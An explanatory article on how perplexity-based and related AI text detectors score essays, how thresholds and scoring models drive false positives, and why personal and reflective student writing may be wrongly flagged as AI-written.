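# Why perplexity-based AI detectors misjudge personal and reflective writing, and the risk of false accusations against students

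## How does a detector turn perplexity into a verdict?

An AI text detector is a program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a piece of text. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American teachers used detectors regularly. A detector gives a text a score, and a score past some cut-off becomes a flag, meaning a verdict that AI wrote some or all of the text. Unlike a plagiarism checker, a detector can't point to a source that the student copied. A flag on a human-written text is a false positive, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector flags.

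The best-known ingredient of these scores is perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. The simplest detectors treat predictable prose as suspect. Reflective writing is first-person writing about the author's own experience, feelings or learning, and it includes personal statements. Its details are specific to one person's life, so by this logic it should be fairly safe, but whether it is safe in practice depends on how detectors calculate perplexity.

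### From word probabilities to a score

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word. More precisely, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the book's example, the model is given the phrase "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the system picks a next word at random in proportion to its probability, adds it to the phrase, and repeats the process with the longer phrase.

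A language model scores an existing text by computing the same next-token probabilities it uses to generate text, but without drawing tokens at random. The detector runs the essay through the model token by token and records the probability the model gave to each token that came next. This model, called the scoring model, is usually not the one a teacher suspects of having written the essay.

Surprisal is minus the logarithm of that recorded probability. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and with natural logarithms a token with probability 0.02 has a surprisal of 3.91. Expected surprisal, also called entropy, is the average surprisal of the possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities. It is high where many continuations are plausible and close to zero where only one is. For "So long and thanks for", the four probabilities above give an expected surprisal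 of about 1.21. If "all" follows, its surprisal is 0.82, a little less than expected. If "that" follows, its surprisal is 2.53, about twice the expected figure. Teachers who ask for clear prose are partly asking for predictable text. *Glitter* (2026), a paper on the readability of administrative documents, notes that text with low overall surprisal is easier to follow, though it may also seem monotonous.

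Perplexity condenses the surprisals of a whole text into one number. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, define it as the inverse of the probability of the whole text, corrected for length by taking the Nth root, where N is the number of tokens. That is the same thing as the exponential of the average surprisal:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens) )

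The sum runs over every token in the text. The resulting perplexity works like a count of the options for the next token. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a language with only three words, red, blue and green. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3 on any text in that language. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue", because it gave four of the five words a high probability.

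Suppose a student's sentence begins "After the funeral" and continues with the four tokens below. The probabilities are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| felt | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| completely | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| seasick | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The average surprisal is 2.07, and the exponential of that is a perplexity of about 8. If "numb" replaces "seasick" and the model gives it a probability of 0.3, the last surprisal drops to 1.20, the average to 1.40 and the perplexity to about 4, half what it was. In an essay of 400 tokens, the same substitution would change the perplexity by less than one per cent, which is one reason most detector makers set a minimum length. Chambers and Kelley report that Turnitin's minimum is 300 words.

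Perplexity is an average, so it doesn't show whether a text is evenly predictable or alternates between cliché and oddity. That variation is usually called burstiness, but the term is used inconsistently. Tarım and Onan's *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) first defines burstiness as the variance of perplexity from sentence to sentence, then measures it as variation in sentence length. The detector company GPTZero has also published both definitions. Its *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* describes variation in perplexity across a document, while its *AI Detection* describes variation in sentence length and structure. Chambers and Kelley mention a third, older sense, the uneven distribution of a particular word through a text. A student told that an essay "lacks burstiness" should ask which sense is meant, because a text can easily have plenty of one kind and little of another.

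### Low perplexity is the suspicious kind

Under the simplest rule, a detector treats low perplexity as a sign of AI and high perplexity as a sign of a human, so a surprising word counts in the writer's favour. Many people have this backwards, perhaps because "high perplexity" sounds like a fault in the writing or a warning.

GPTZero's help page illustrates the rule with the sentence opening "Hi there, I am an AI". Continuing it with "assistant" gives low perplexity, which suggests machine text, while "detector" gives much higher perplexity, which suggests a human author. Language models pick words according to their own probabilities, so probable words dominate their output. *TurQUaz at GenAI Detection Task 1* (Keleş and Kutlu, 2025) gives the standard argument that people, by contrast, do not always use the statistically likeliest word. Random sampling would still produce some improbable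 words, since a token with probability 0.02 should turn up one time in fifty. But the people who run models often reduce the randomness. For *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) generated 15,000 answers with the model Mistral-7B, using settings that shift weight towards likelier tokens and exclude the least likely ones.

Baidya and colleagues used GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, to score human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. The median perplexity was 44 for the human answers and 11 for ChatGPT's. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, Basani and Chen (2025) also used a GPT-2 model to score 200 human essays and 200 GPT-4-Turbo essays on comparable topics. The AI essays clustered at lower average surprisal, and surprisal varied less within each one. The human essays were more spread out on both measures.

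That spread leads to errors because some of the human essays score in the same range as the machine ones. *Perplexing Perplexity*, a 2023 blog post, produced a false positive on its first and only attempt. It tested the version of GPTZero available at the time on a human-written paragraph about Immanuel Kant, made deliberately dull with short, repetitive sentences and no unexpected words. GPTZero gave the paragraph a perplexity of 22 and judged that AI had probably written all of it.

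AI text does not always have low perplexity. Mindner, Schlippe and Schaaff (2023), in *Classification of Human- and AI-Generated Texts*, found GPT-2 perplexities around 25 for text that ChatGPT wrote from scratch and closer to 50 for human text, but the low values largely disappeared when ChatGPT rephrased an existing Wikipedia passage. In Keleş and Kutlu's data, human texts had lower median perplexity than AI texts in Russian and, very slightly, in German. The rule that AI text scores lower than human text is therefore a tendency, and researchers measured it mostly on models that are now old. The gap may be wider or narrower for the models that students use today.

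### Drawing the line

A detector turns a perplexity score into a verdict by comparing it with a threshold that someone has chosen. With a plain perplexity rule, it flags any text that scores below the threshold. Raising the threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text, and lowering it does the reverse. As long as the scores for human and AI text overlap, no threshold can catch all the AI text without flagging some human text.

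In Keleş and Kutlu's English data, scored with a small Llama model, the median perplexity was 9.7 for AI texts and 19.3 for human texts. A detector that flags everything below 19.3 would therefore flag half of the human texts. Lowering the threshold to 9.7 would presumably clear most of the human texts, but it would miss half of the AI texts. Between these two values, a lower threshold means fewer false positives but more missed AI texts, and the rate of that tradeoff depends on how the two sets of scores overlap.

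Researchers often summarise the overlap with the AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen AI text as more AI-like than a randomly chosen human text. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Baidya and colleagues got about 0.9 from perplexity alone. With GPT-2 Small and the threshold that best suited the ChatGPT comparison, the detector judged 88 per cent of texts correctly, so it got roughly one in eight wrong. Their method for picking the threshold gives the two error rates equal weight, but in a misconduct case one error lets a cheat pass and the other accuses somebody innocent. A school that cares more about avoiding false accusations should want a much stricter threshold than the one that maximises accuracy. Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai (2024), in *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text*, suggest that catching most AI text at a low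 false positive rate takes an AUC in the high 0.9s.

### Three kinds of detector

A plain perplexity detector flags a text when its perplexity falls below a threshold, but other detectors work differently. A relative detector compares the text's surprisal with the surprisal that the scoring model's probabilities implied at each word. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to tell human texts from AI texts, with no fixed rule about perplexity.

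Only the plain perplexity detector always clears a high-perplexity essay. The other two may flag one, although a trained classifier can still be less likely to flag text with high perplexity. Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a classifier that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, then checked which features of a post went with a higher AI score. Posts with higher perplexity were less likely to be flagged. Burstiness, meaning variation in sentence length, made no detectable difference.

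Some detectors also mix these categories. Basani and Chen's own detector computes nine statistics from a text's surprisals, including their average, their variance and the size of the changes between consecutive tokens, and feeds them into a trained classifier. GPTZero used perplexity and burstiness alongside other features until autumn 2023, when it dropped both for a different design.

### The score depends on the scoring model

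An essay's perplexity, unlike its word count, depends on the language model used to measure it as well as on the text. Jurafsky and Martin trained three very simple language models on the same newspaper articles and tested them on the same 1.5 million words. The perplexities were 962, 170 and 109, falling as the models took more of the preceding words into account.

A perplexity threshold tuned for one scoring model is unreliable with another. Baidya and colleagues scored one set of human answers with five models. The median perplexity was 44 with GPT-2 Small and 26 with GPT-2 XL, a larger model from the same family. A detector that flags text scoring below 30 would therefore flag fewer than half of these answers using GPT-2 Small and more than half using GPT-2 XL. The AI text also scored lower with GPT-2 XL, so the separation between human and AI text hardly changed, and switching models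 need not make a detector worse if its threshold is reset. GPTZero states on its help page that, as a rule of thumb, a perplexity above 85 more likely than not means a human source, but it also acknowledges that there is no absolute scale. A student therefore can't tell how a detector would judge an essay by comparing the score from a free perplexity calculator with 85.

### The missing question

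A detector normally receives the essay without the assignment question, but the probability of each word depends on all the text before it. If the question asks students to reflect on a placement in a dialysis unit, a detector without the question will assign a fairly low probability to "dialysis" in the opening line, even though the word is highly predictable to anyone who has read the question.

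Taguchi and colleagues measured how much worse detection gets when the detector can't see the prompt behind a text. They took 200 human texts from a news dataset, had a Llama 2 chat model write summaries, and used GPT-2 XL to score everything on average log-likelihood, which ranks texts exactly as perplexity does. The AUC was 0.998 when GPT-2 XL was given the prompts and 0.474, slightly worse than chance, when it wasn't.

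The second figure overstates how well the method works, because only the AI texts came with a prompt, while the human texts had no extra context in either condition. A request for a summary also includes the article itself, which contains most of the summary's vocabulary. An essay question reveals far less of the answer. Baidya and colleagues also withheld the questions, and perplexity still separated their human and AI answers with an AUC of about 0.9. How much withholding the prompt hurts detection seems to depend on how much of the answer the prompt contains.

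Leaving out the question generally makes an essay's subject matter look more surprising, whoever wrote it, and so raises its perplexity, though it is less clear by how much. With a plain perplexity detector, this mostly helps AI text escape detection on unusual assignments. It does not explain why a detector would flag a student's own account of the dialysis unit.

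## What makes opinion and reflective writing more or less predictable?

A student writing about a dialysis unit describes what happened there, which only the student and a few other people know. The student also describes feelings and lessons, and thousands of students have already written about similar ones in similar words. A language model usually predicts the events badly and the feelings and lessons well, so the perplexity of a reflective essay depends a good deal on how much of each it contains.

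### One event, written twice

The two passages below are invented, and both describe the same mistake by an imaginary student nurse. Bold type marks words that a language model would probably assign a low probability. These marks are guesses, since no model has scored either passage.

The first is idiosyncratic:

> Second Tuesday at **Harrow Lane**, bay four. Mr **Adeyinka** asked was I the new girl or the **old** new girl. I'd taped his line with a **kink** in it and the machine did its **three-note** alarm, same as my **nan's microwave**, so for about a second I was waiting for **soup**. **Denise** sorted it with one **finger**. He said **nowt**. I've been practising since, at home, on a **hosepipe**.

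The second is formulaic:

> During my placement on a **dialysis** unit, I made a mistake when **taping** a patient's line, which caused the machine's alarm to sound. At the time, I felt anxious and embarrassed. Looking back, I realise that I should have asked for help. This experience taught me the importance of attention to detail and good communication. In future, I will make sure that I check my work carefully and ask for support when I need it.

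After "This experience taught me the", the word "importance" is almost certain to come next, and "of" is even more certain to follow it. Almost nothing in the formulaic passage is hard to predict after it mentions dialysis and the tape. The idiosyncratic passage has a surprise in nearly every sentence, although many of its words ("for about a second I was") are ordinary.

Both accounts could be honest. A teacher might well prefer the second because it states a feeling, a lesson and a plan, but a detector that uses only perplexity would be more likely to flag it than the first.

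### What raises perplexity

The names of private individuals are the simplest case. A model usually splits an uncommon surname into several tokens, and the first is the hardest to predict because almost any name could follow "Mr". By the second mention of Mr Adeyinka, the model gives the name a much higher probability because it has already appeared in the text.

Remembered details and digressions can also be hard to predict. The word "microwave" is unlikely in a paragraph about dialysis, but once it has appeared, "soup" becomes more likely. Dialect words such as "nowt" are rare in most of the text that models are trained on. When a bilingual writer changes language mid-sentence, the text should be hardest to predict at the switch and easier afterwards, provided the model was trained on both languages. Misspellings break words into unusual tokens, but a common one like "definately" is probably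 easier to predict than a random typo because it appears so often in training text. These effects follow from how perplexity works, but nobody seems to have measured how large each one is in student essays.

A single unusual word can greatly increase a sentence's perplexity. *HowkGPT* (Vasilatos, Alam and colleagues, 2023), which describes an early detector for university homework, includes a sentence that ChatGPT would have finished with "responsibly". Changing that word to "trustworthily" made the sentence's perplexity 3.2 times as high. One word has far less effect in a whole essay, but several together can matter. If ten words in a 300-token passage each have a surprisal 7 higher than the ordinary words they replace, the average surprisal rises by 70/300, or about 0.23. The perplexity then rises by about 26 per cent, because exp(0.23) is roughly 1.26, so a passage that would have scored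 18 scores nearly 23.

Writing like this helps explain why *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) found a long tail of high perplexities among human answers.

The missing assignment question probably matters less for reflective work than for other essays. It might explain why the student is writing about a hospital, but it can't help a detector predict the name Denise.

The evidence that real memories are less predictable than made-up ones is weak. In *Imagined versus Remembered Stories*, Sap, Smith and colleagues (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to score the predictability of sentences in nearly 7,000 diary-like stories by paid online participants. Some described a recent experience, some retold theirs months later, and others imagined an experience on the same topic. The real stories contained more concrete words, but their sentences were on average as predictable as those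 in imagined stories when GPT-3 had a summary of the story and all the earlier sentences.

The researchers did find that imagined stories scored higher on another measure, which they called sequentiality. It measures how much the earlier sentences improve the model's predictions, compared with the summary alone. Two later papers cast doubt on this result. *From Stories to Statistics* (Sunny, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) criticised the method because all the summaries came from the autobiographical stories. *Fiction Flows* (Piper, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with several models and found that the difference shrank substantially when the measure was calculated differently. So a student can't count on a true story having higher perplexity than an invented one. Unexpected wording raises perplexity, and people can remember an event vividly but still describe it in stock phrases.

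### What lowers it

Many students learn to reflect by following a framework. Gibbs' reflective cycle, which is common in nursing and teacher training, has six stages: description, feelings, evaluation, analysis, conclusion and action plan. A shorter framework uses the questions "What? So what? Now what?" Each stage has familiar openings, such as "At the time, I felt" or "If this happened again, I would". A class using the same framework will write essays with the same structure, and language models have been trained on many essays like them.

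Assignments can prescribe the same moves without naming a framework. *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a reflective essay that students wrote in Estonian. In 300 to 350 words, they had to describe a lecture and what they learned, include a reaction, question or feeling, connect the content to their prior knowledge or values, link it to a broader theory or social phenomenon, and explain how they might use it in future. That leaves about 60 to 70 words for each move, with little room for unexpected personal details.

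The same paper rates the depth of the essays on a scale. Essays that only record events or opinions get the lowest level, those that give reasons get a higher one, and those in which writers question their own views and consider alternatives get the highest. A student could do all of that in highly original language, but the scale gives no credit for specific detail itself, so a student near the word limit has a reason to cut the mention of Mr Adeyinka and keep "this made me question my assumptions".

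Sap and colleagues' data offer some indirect support for the idea that reflection is more predictable than narration. For 240 of the stories, eight people marked which sentences described events. Sentences with no event had more words about thinking and feeling and fewer concrete words, so they are the closest thing in the data to reflection. They also scored higher on sequentiality than sentences describing major events, meaning that the earlier text added more to their predictability. This evidence is suggestive at best, given the doubts about that measure.

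Opinion essays tend to follow a template. A student who must agree or disagree with a statement usually picks a side, gives two or three reasons, answers an objection and restates the position. *Context is Enough* (Sunny, Gupta and Sreekumar, 2025) used three mid-sized language models to analyse about 3,600 student essays on two such tasks, a letter to a newspaper about the effects of computers and an essay about censorship in libraries, along with 6,483 essays on 44 other prompts. Essays whose sentences were more predictable from the preceding text tended to get higher marks from human raters for organisation or cohesion. They also tended to get higher marks for other qualities, so predictability may partly reflect good writing in general, including correct grammar and spelling. A student who improves an essay by the usual standards may therefore also lower its perplexity.

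Stock phrases do not guarantee low perplexity. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) includes a deliberately empty text full of tautologies and boilerplate. Its perplexity under Meta's Llama 3.1-8B was 17.4, slightly higher than the 15.1 of a properly written explanation. Empty prose can still be a little awkward, and awkward wording is less predictable, which raises perplexity.

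### Polishing

Editing generally replaces odd wording with conventional wording, so it should lower perplexity. The best measurements are of editing by AI. For *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) asked three recent models to improve 300 first-person stories from sources including Reddit, oral histories and written recollections. The originals had an average perplexity of 22.8 when scored with the small version of GPT-2. The average fell to 17.7 after editing by GPT-5.4, to 20.7 after editing by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 21.8 after editing by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

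At the same time, one standard measure of lexical diversity rose by 53 per cent. A wider vocabulary therefore doesn't make a text less predictable if each new word is the one a model would predict in that position, and a student who uses a thesaurus to make their writing look more human may gain nothing.

The edits also moved the stories towards formulaic reflection. Phrases like "I walked" and "I saw" became rarer, while "looking back" and "I now realize" became more common. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice didn't stop the increase in retrospective phrases. This is awkward for some students, because reflective frameworks encourage them to write some of the same phrases that AI editing adds.

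How much editing lowers perplexity depends on both the editor and the scoring model. In Chang, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis*, a small Llama 3 model edited or summarised human texts and then scored the results. Average perplexity fell from 17.7 to 8.0, a much bigger drop than any in van Nuenen's data, presumably because the model was scoring its own wording. *AI vs. Human* (2023) found that scientific abstracts polished by GPT-3 had about the same perplexity as abstracts by people when scored by SciBERT, a model specialised in scientific text. A tutor or an ordinary grammar checker probably also lowers the perplexity of a student's essay, though by less than an AI editor does, but these experiments didn't test that.

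### Personal engagement and perplexity

People often say that AI writing is impersonal, and there is good evidence that ChatGPT 4's argumentative essays were. *Does ChatGPT write like a student?* (Jiang and Hyland, 2025), a University of East Anglia study, compared 145 argumentative essays by British university students with 145 that ChatGPT 4 wrote on the same topics. Engagement markers, where a writer addresses or involves the reader, appeared 16.99 times per thousand words in the students' essays and 5.40 times in ChatGPT's. The students asked 134 questions and made 91 personal asides, while ChatGPT asked 6 questions and made no personal asides.

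We can be unusually confident that humans wrote the student essays in this comparison. Some of the students were looking forward to the completion of the Channel Tunnel, so they were writing about three decades before ChatGPT existed. The evidence about AI writing is narrower. For the topic of transport, for example, the researchers asked ChatGPT for 16 persuasive essays in a single prompt and told it that it was competent in academic writing. A request for a chattier style might have produced more questions and asides. A companion study, Jiang and Hyland (2025), *Rhetorical distinctions*, found that ChatGPT's essays also had fewer hedges, boosters (words such as "clearly") and expressions of attitude.

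Neither result is strong evidence about perplexity, because the researchers counted rhetorical features and didn't calculate the probability of any word. An essay can be full of engagement and still have low perplexity, since many of the features they counted are very common phrases like "we need to" and "of course". In one aside that Jiang and Hyland quote, "(hopefully in the near future)", the opening bracket may be unexpected, but "near future" is very predictable. The essays were also arguments about public issues, so the figures may not apply to reflective writing, where a personal voice is part of the assignment and an AI model would presumably imitate one.

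### Perplexity by genre

Chang and colleagues measured human writing in four genres, using 1,000 texts of 100 to 500 words for each. The table also includes van Nuenen's figure for personal stories because it comes from the same size of GPT-2.

| Human-written text | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Llama 3 (3 billion parameters) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 47.2 | 28.0 | Chang and colleagues |
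| Scientific abstracts | 44.1 | 20.1 | Chang and colleagues |
| Wikipedia | 26.1 | 9.7 | Chang and colleagues |
| News | 23.1 | 12.8 | Chang and colleagues |
| Personal stories | 22.8 | no figure | van Nuenen |

Film reviews, a form of opinion writing, have the highest perplexity in the table. Personal stories have the lowest, about level with news, so personal writing is not necessarily unpredictable. The two papers may have prepared and averaged their texts differently, so a gap of a point or two means nothing, but the gap between reviews and personal stories is too large to dismiss. Reviews are full of titles and actors' names, which may account for some of the gap, and the stories probably rely more on everyday words about family, work and feelings.

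Perplexity also varies within a genre. *Good Books are Complex Matters* (2024) found that bestselling novels had lower perplexity than average, while canonical novels and those by Nobel laureates had the highest.

If genres differ this much, a single threshold will suit some assignments better than others. *AI vs. Human* used separate thresholds, 2.6 for scientific abstracts and 4.6 for short encyclopaedia entries. These numbers are so low because they are on SciBERT's perplexity scale.

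Vasilatos and colleagues applied the idea to coursework by using GPT-2 to score answers to ten questions from each of 32 courses at New York University Abu Dhabi. Each question had three student answers and three ChatGPT answers, and teachers had labelled it by the kind of knowledge and thinking it required. With one method of choosing thresholds, the best perplexity threshold was 19 for factual questions and 22 for conceptual ones. An answer with a perplexity of 20 would therefore count as human if the question was factual and as AI-written if it was conceptual.

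The perplexity thresholds depended on how they were chosen and which questions were included. For questions that asked students to create something, one method gave a threshold of 15.5 and another gave 31.5. Both gave 25 once the researchers removed questions involving mathematics or code, where human answers also tend to have low perplexity. With those questions removed, using a separate threshold for each kind of knowledge improved accuracy by roughly 4 to 10 per cent. On the full data, separate thresholds helped little or not at all, except in one small category.

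That category, which the researchers called metacognitive, is the closest to reflective writing. It covered questions about a person's own thinking, and the answers mostly gave personal opinions and thoughts. The detector classified every test answer in this category correctly, and the students' answers had high perplexity. The result seems encouraging for reflective writers, but Vasilatos and colleagues called it surprising and said it needed more investigation. They had kept only a tenth of their data for testing, around 190 answers across all four kinds of knowledge, so the perfect score may be based on only a few texts. Their explanation was that language models couldn't express feelings, opinions and thoughts convincingly. That claim was questionable in 2023 and is clearly out of date now that models add "I now realize" to other people's stories without being asked.

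No published study appears to measure the perplexity of student reflective assignments directly. The nearest evidence is mixed. Opinions in the *HowkGPT* data had high perplexity, while van Nuenen's personal stories scored about the same as news. Reflective writing therefore has no single level of perplexity. It includes both a placement diary in a student's own idiom and a 350-word essay built on Gibbs' cycle. Even if the diary scores well above a detector's threshold, the essay may fall below it and be flagged as AI-written.

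## Can writing with high perplexity still be flagged as AI?

Yes, but a plain perplexity detector with a sensible threshold shouldn't flag it, because it passes any essay that scores above the threshold. If a detector flags an essay that has high perplexity under the detector's own scoring model, either the threshold is too high or the verdict depends on something besides the essay's overall perplexity.

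Some of the possible causes are better supported than others. Researchers have shown clearly that a badly placed threshold can flag almost any human text, and there is fairly good evidence that trained classifiers flag human writing because of features other than perplexity. A relative detector's formula allows it to flag a surprising text, but nobody seems to have tested whether this happens with reflective essays. There is less evidence for two other possible causes, that AI text has become as surprising as human text and that detectors score essays passage by passage.

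### Surprising, but less so than expected

An AI model can produce surprising text if the user asks for something odd. *DACTYL* (2025), a paper about a collection of AI texts for testing detectors, describes a case involving a capybara and an astrophysicist. Those two words rarely occur together, so the AI's response had high perplexity, and both GPTZero and an older detector called DetectGPT failed to flag it. A relative detector corrects for this by judging each word against the surprisal expected at that point, so an odd subject alone no longer makes a text look human. The same correction also removes some of the protection that an unusual subject gives a student against being falsely flagged.

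The best-documented relative detector is the one that Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, describe. At each position in an essay, the detector calculates three numbers from the scoring model's probabilities: the surprisal of the token that the student used, the expected surprisal, and the variance of the surprisal, which shows how far a random pick from the model's predictions would typically land from the expected value. It adds up each number over the whole essay and combines the totals:

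score = (total expected surprisal − total surprisal) / √(total variance)

Bao and colleagues write the same formula using log-probability instead of surprisal. They subtract the expected log-probability from the text's log-probability, then divide by the standard deviation. The order of subtraction is reversed because surprisal is the negative of log-probability. The variances add up because each random pick is independent of the others and always follows the student's real words. When nobody knows which model might have written a text, they use one model for the random picks and another to score them, but the idea is the same.

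In their data, AI texts typically scored about 3 and human texts about 0. A score of 3 means that the text was three standard deviations more probable than a set of random picks would have been. A model that picked every token in proportion to its own probabilities would also average 0 when scoring its own text, because picks above and below the expected surprisal would cancel out. AI text scores higher when a setting pushes the model towards likelier tokens, and Bao and colleagues suspect that chatbot training has the same effect. The score therefore measures a steady preference for likelier tokens, which a person can also have.

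Suppose two texts have 100 tokens each, and the surprisal at every position has a standard deviation of 2 nats, the unit for surprisal measured with natural logarithms. The variance for each text is then 4 per token and 400 in total, so the standard deviation of its total surprisal is 20 nats.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Average expected surprisal | 3.9 | 2.3 |
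| Perplexity | 30 | 10 |
| Total expected surprisal minus total surprisal | 50 | 0 |
| Relative score | 50/20 = 2.5 | 0/20 = 0 |
| Plain rule: flag a perplexity below 20 | pass | flag |
| Relative rule: flag a score above 2 | flag | pass |

The relative detector flags Text A but not Text B, even though Text A has three times the perplexity. Text A's words are fairly surprising, but less surprising than expected from the scoring model's predictions. Text B is very predictable, but no more so than expected.

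The relative score also depends on length. If Text A continued in the same way to 400 tokens, the numerator would be four times as large but the standard deviation only twice as large, so the score would double to 5. At 50 tokens, the score would be about 1.8, and the text would pass. With a fixed cut-off, a long essay with a slight bias toward more likely words can therefore fail even though a short one with the same bias passes.

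Reflective writing might resemble Text A because it has many points where the writer could say almost anything. Suppose that after "I felt" the scoring model gives ten common feelings a probability of 0.05 each and spreads the remaining half evenly over 1,000 rarer words. The expected surprisal is 5.3. If the student writes "tired", one of the common ten, the surprisal is 3.0. A whole text at that level would have a perplexity of 20, which is moderately high, but 3.0 is still 2.3 less than expected. "Seasick", from the rarer group, would have a surprisal of 7.6, or 2.3 more than expected. A student who keeps choosing the plain word at points like this could end up with both fairly high perplexity and a high relative score. Stock phrases such as "the importance of" would affect the relative score much less, because the expected surprisal within them is already close to zero.

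This is only a hypothesis, and the nearest evidence doesn't support a strong version of it. In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested twelve detectors on about 15,000 human documents in eight genres, along with AI texts on the same topics. For each genre, they looked for the cut-off at which a detector would flag 5 per cent of the human texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, Fast-DetectGPT needed a slightly lower cut-off for Reddit posts (0.87) than for film reviews (0.90) or news (0.92). If personal writing generally resembled Text A, the cut-off for Reddit posts would have been higher than for news. So personal and opinion writing as a whole doesn't seem to be at special risk from this detector, although individual essays still could be.

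A relative detector can also keep false positives low on narrative writing if the cut-off is suitable. Bao and colleagues found that Fast-DetectGPT could detect 87 per cent of ChatGPT's stories while flagging 1 per cent of human-written ones.

*Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) describes another detector, which shuffles a text and measures how its perplexity changes, on the basis that shuffling affects AI text more than human text. This detector can also flag a text that had high perplexity before shuffling.

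### A cut-off in the wrong place

A detector that flags text below a perplexity threshold avoids flagging surprising writing only if the threshold is low enough. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on manuscripts from an English editing service, converted each detector's score to a scale from 0 to 1, and flagged everything above 0.5. One detector uses only average log-probability, which is equivalent to using perplexity. The conversion formula puts this detector's 0.5 mark at an average surprisal of 5, or a perplexity of about 148, so it would flag even a text with a perplexity of 100. It flagged 99.6 per cent of the manuscripts from before ChatGPT.

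Nobody should run a detector this way in a school. Park and colleagues used a single cut-off of 0.5 so that they could compare detectors under the same conditions, and they warn that the false positive rates depend on it. For many detectors, the score is only a statistic rescaled to fall between 0 and 1. But 0.5 is tempting to anyone who downloads a free detector, because a score in that range looks like a probability and 0.5 looks like "more likely than not".

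Li and Wan (2025), in *Who Writes What*, reprint figures from *RAID* to warn against such cut-offs. The detector GLTR, which scores a text by how highly GPT-2 ranks each of its words, flagged 99.3 per cent of the human texts with a cut-off of 0.5 and 0.05 per cent with a cut-off of 0.95. For Fast-DetectGPT, the same change reduced the false positive rate from 23.2 to 1.7 per cent. An accuracy claim for a detector therefore means little without its cut-off.

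The four commercial detectors that Dugan and colleagues tested in January 2024 did much better at a threshold of 0.5. GPTZero flagged almost none of the human texts, and ZeroGPT, the worst of the four, flagged 1.4 per cent. Extreme errors of this kind are mainly a risk with free research detectors, although a commercial one can also be badly calibrated for a kind of writing its makers didn't test.

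The remedy is to set the cut-off using human texts of the same kind as those being checked. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) gives a simple procedure. Suppose a school has 200 reflective essays from before ChatGPT and wants a false positive rate of 1 per cent. It runs them all through the detector, ranks the scores from lowest to highest, and puts the cut-off at the 198th, so that no more than two essays score above it. The paper sets a separate cut-off for each genre in the *RAID* data, and notes that the rate on new texts may differ from the target. With only 200 essays the difference could be large, because the cut-off depends on the two or three most AI-like essays.

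Even a perfectly calibrated detector would make some errors. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) explains a standard result about the best possible detector, which knows exactly how likely each text is to come from a human or an AI. If human and AI texts are equally common, its average error rate is half the overlap between their distributions. With an overlap of 10 per cent, no detector could get the average below 5 per cent. Schnell also points out that human writing has no single distribution, since a novelist's fifteenth draft and a schoolchild's exam answer have little in common. A cut-off that suits one kind of human writer may fail another.

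Park and colleagues also measured how editing changes the scores, using 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English speakers, each before and after professional editing. The editors could use AI tools to catch mechanical errors but not to rewrite. The table gives the share of manuscripts that five of the detectors flagged, counting only those from 2018 to 2022, when AI is unlikely to have written any of them.

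| Detector | Type | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | plain perplexity | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | relative | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Binoculars | relative | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | trained classifier | 21.9% | 8.9% |
| RADAR | trained classifier | 75.8% | 70.1% |

False positive rates across all 13 detectors ranged from 0 to 100 per cent on the same human manuscripts. The exact figures are uncertain, since another table in the paper gives RADAR a rate of 88.3 per cent for the same period. The cut-off also explains much of the spread. For Fast-DetectGPT, a converted score of 0.5 corresponds to a raw score of 0, which is about the average Bao and colleagues found for human text.

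Comparing each manuscript before and after editing is more informative, because each one serves as its own baseline. The same human edits made Fast-DetectGPT more likely to flag a manuscript and MAGE much less likely to. More editing generally changed the scores more. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 among the most lightly edited fifth of manuscripts and by 0.21 among the most heavily edited fifth. But the amount of editing explained at most about 4 per cent of the variation in score changes, so it poorly predicts how any one text's score will change.

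Students who get help from a writing tutor therefore can't tell whether it will raise or lower their risk of being flagged unless they know which detector their school uses. The collection does include 22,639 application essays, which are probably similar to personal statements, but Park and colleagues don't report separate results for them.

### When AI text is just as surprising

Perplexity detection relies on AI text being less surprising than human text. If that stops being true, a detector that flags text below a perplexity threshold will miss more AI text, but it won't start flagging surprising essays. The risk to students is that the detector's makers might respond by raising the threshold, which would flag more human writing. They might also train a new detector on examples in which the AI texts are the surprising ones, and it could then flag students' essays for being surprising.

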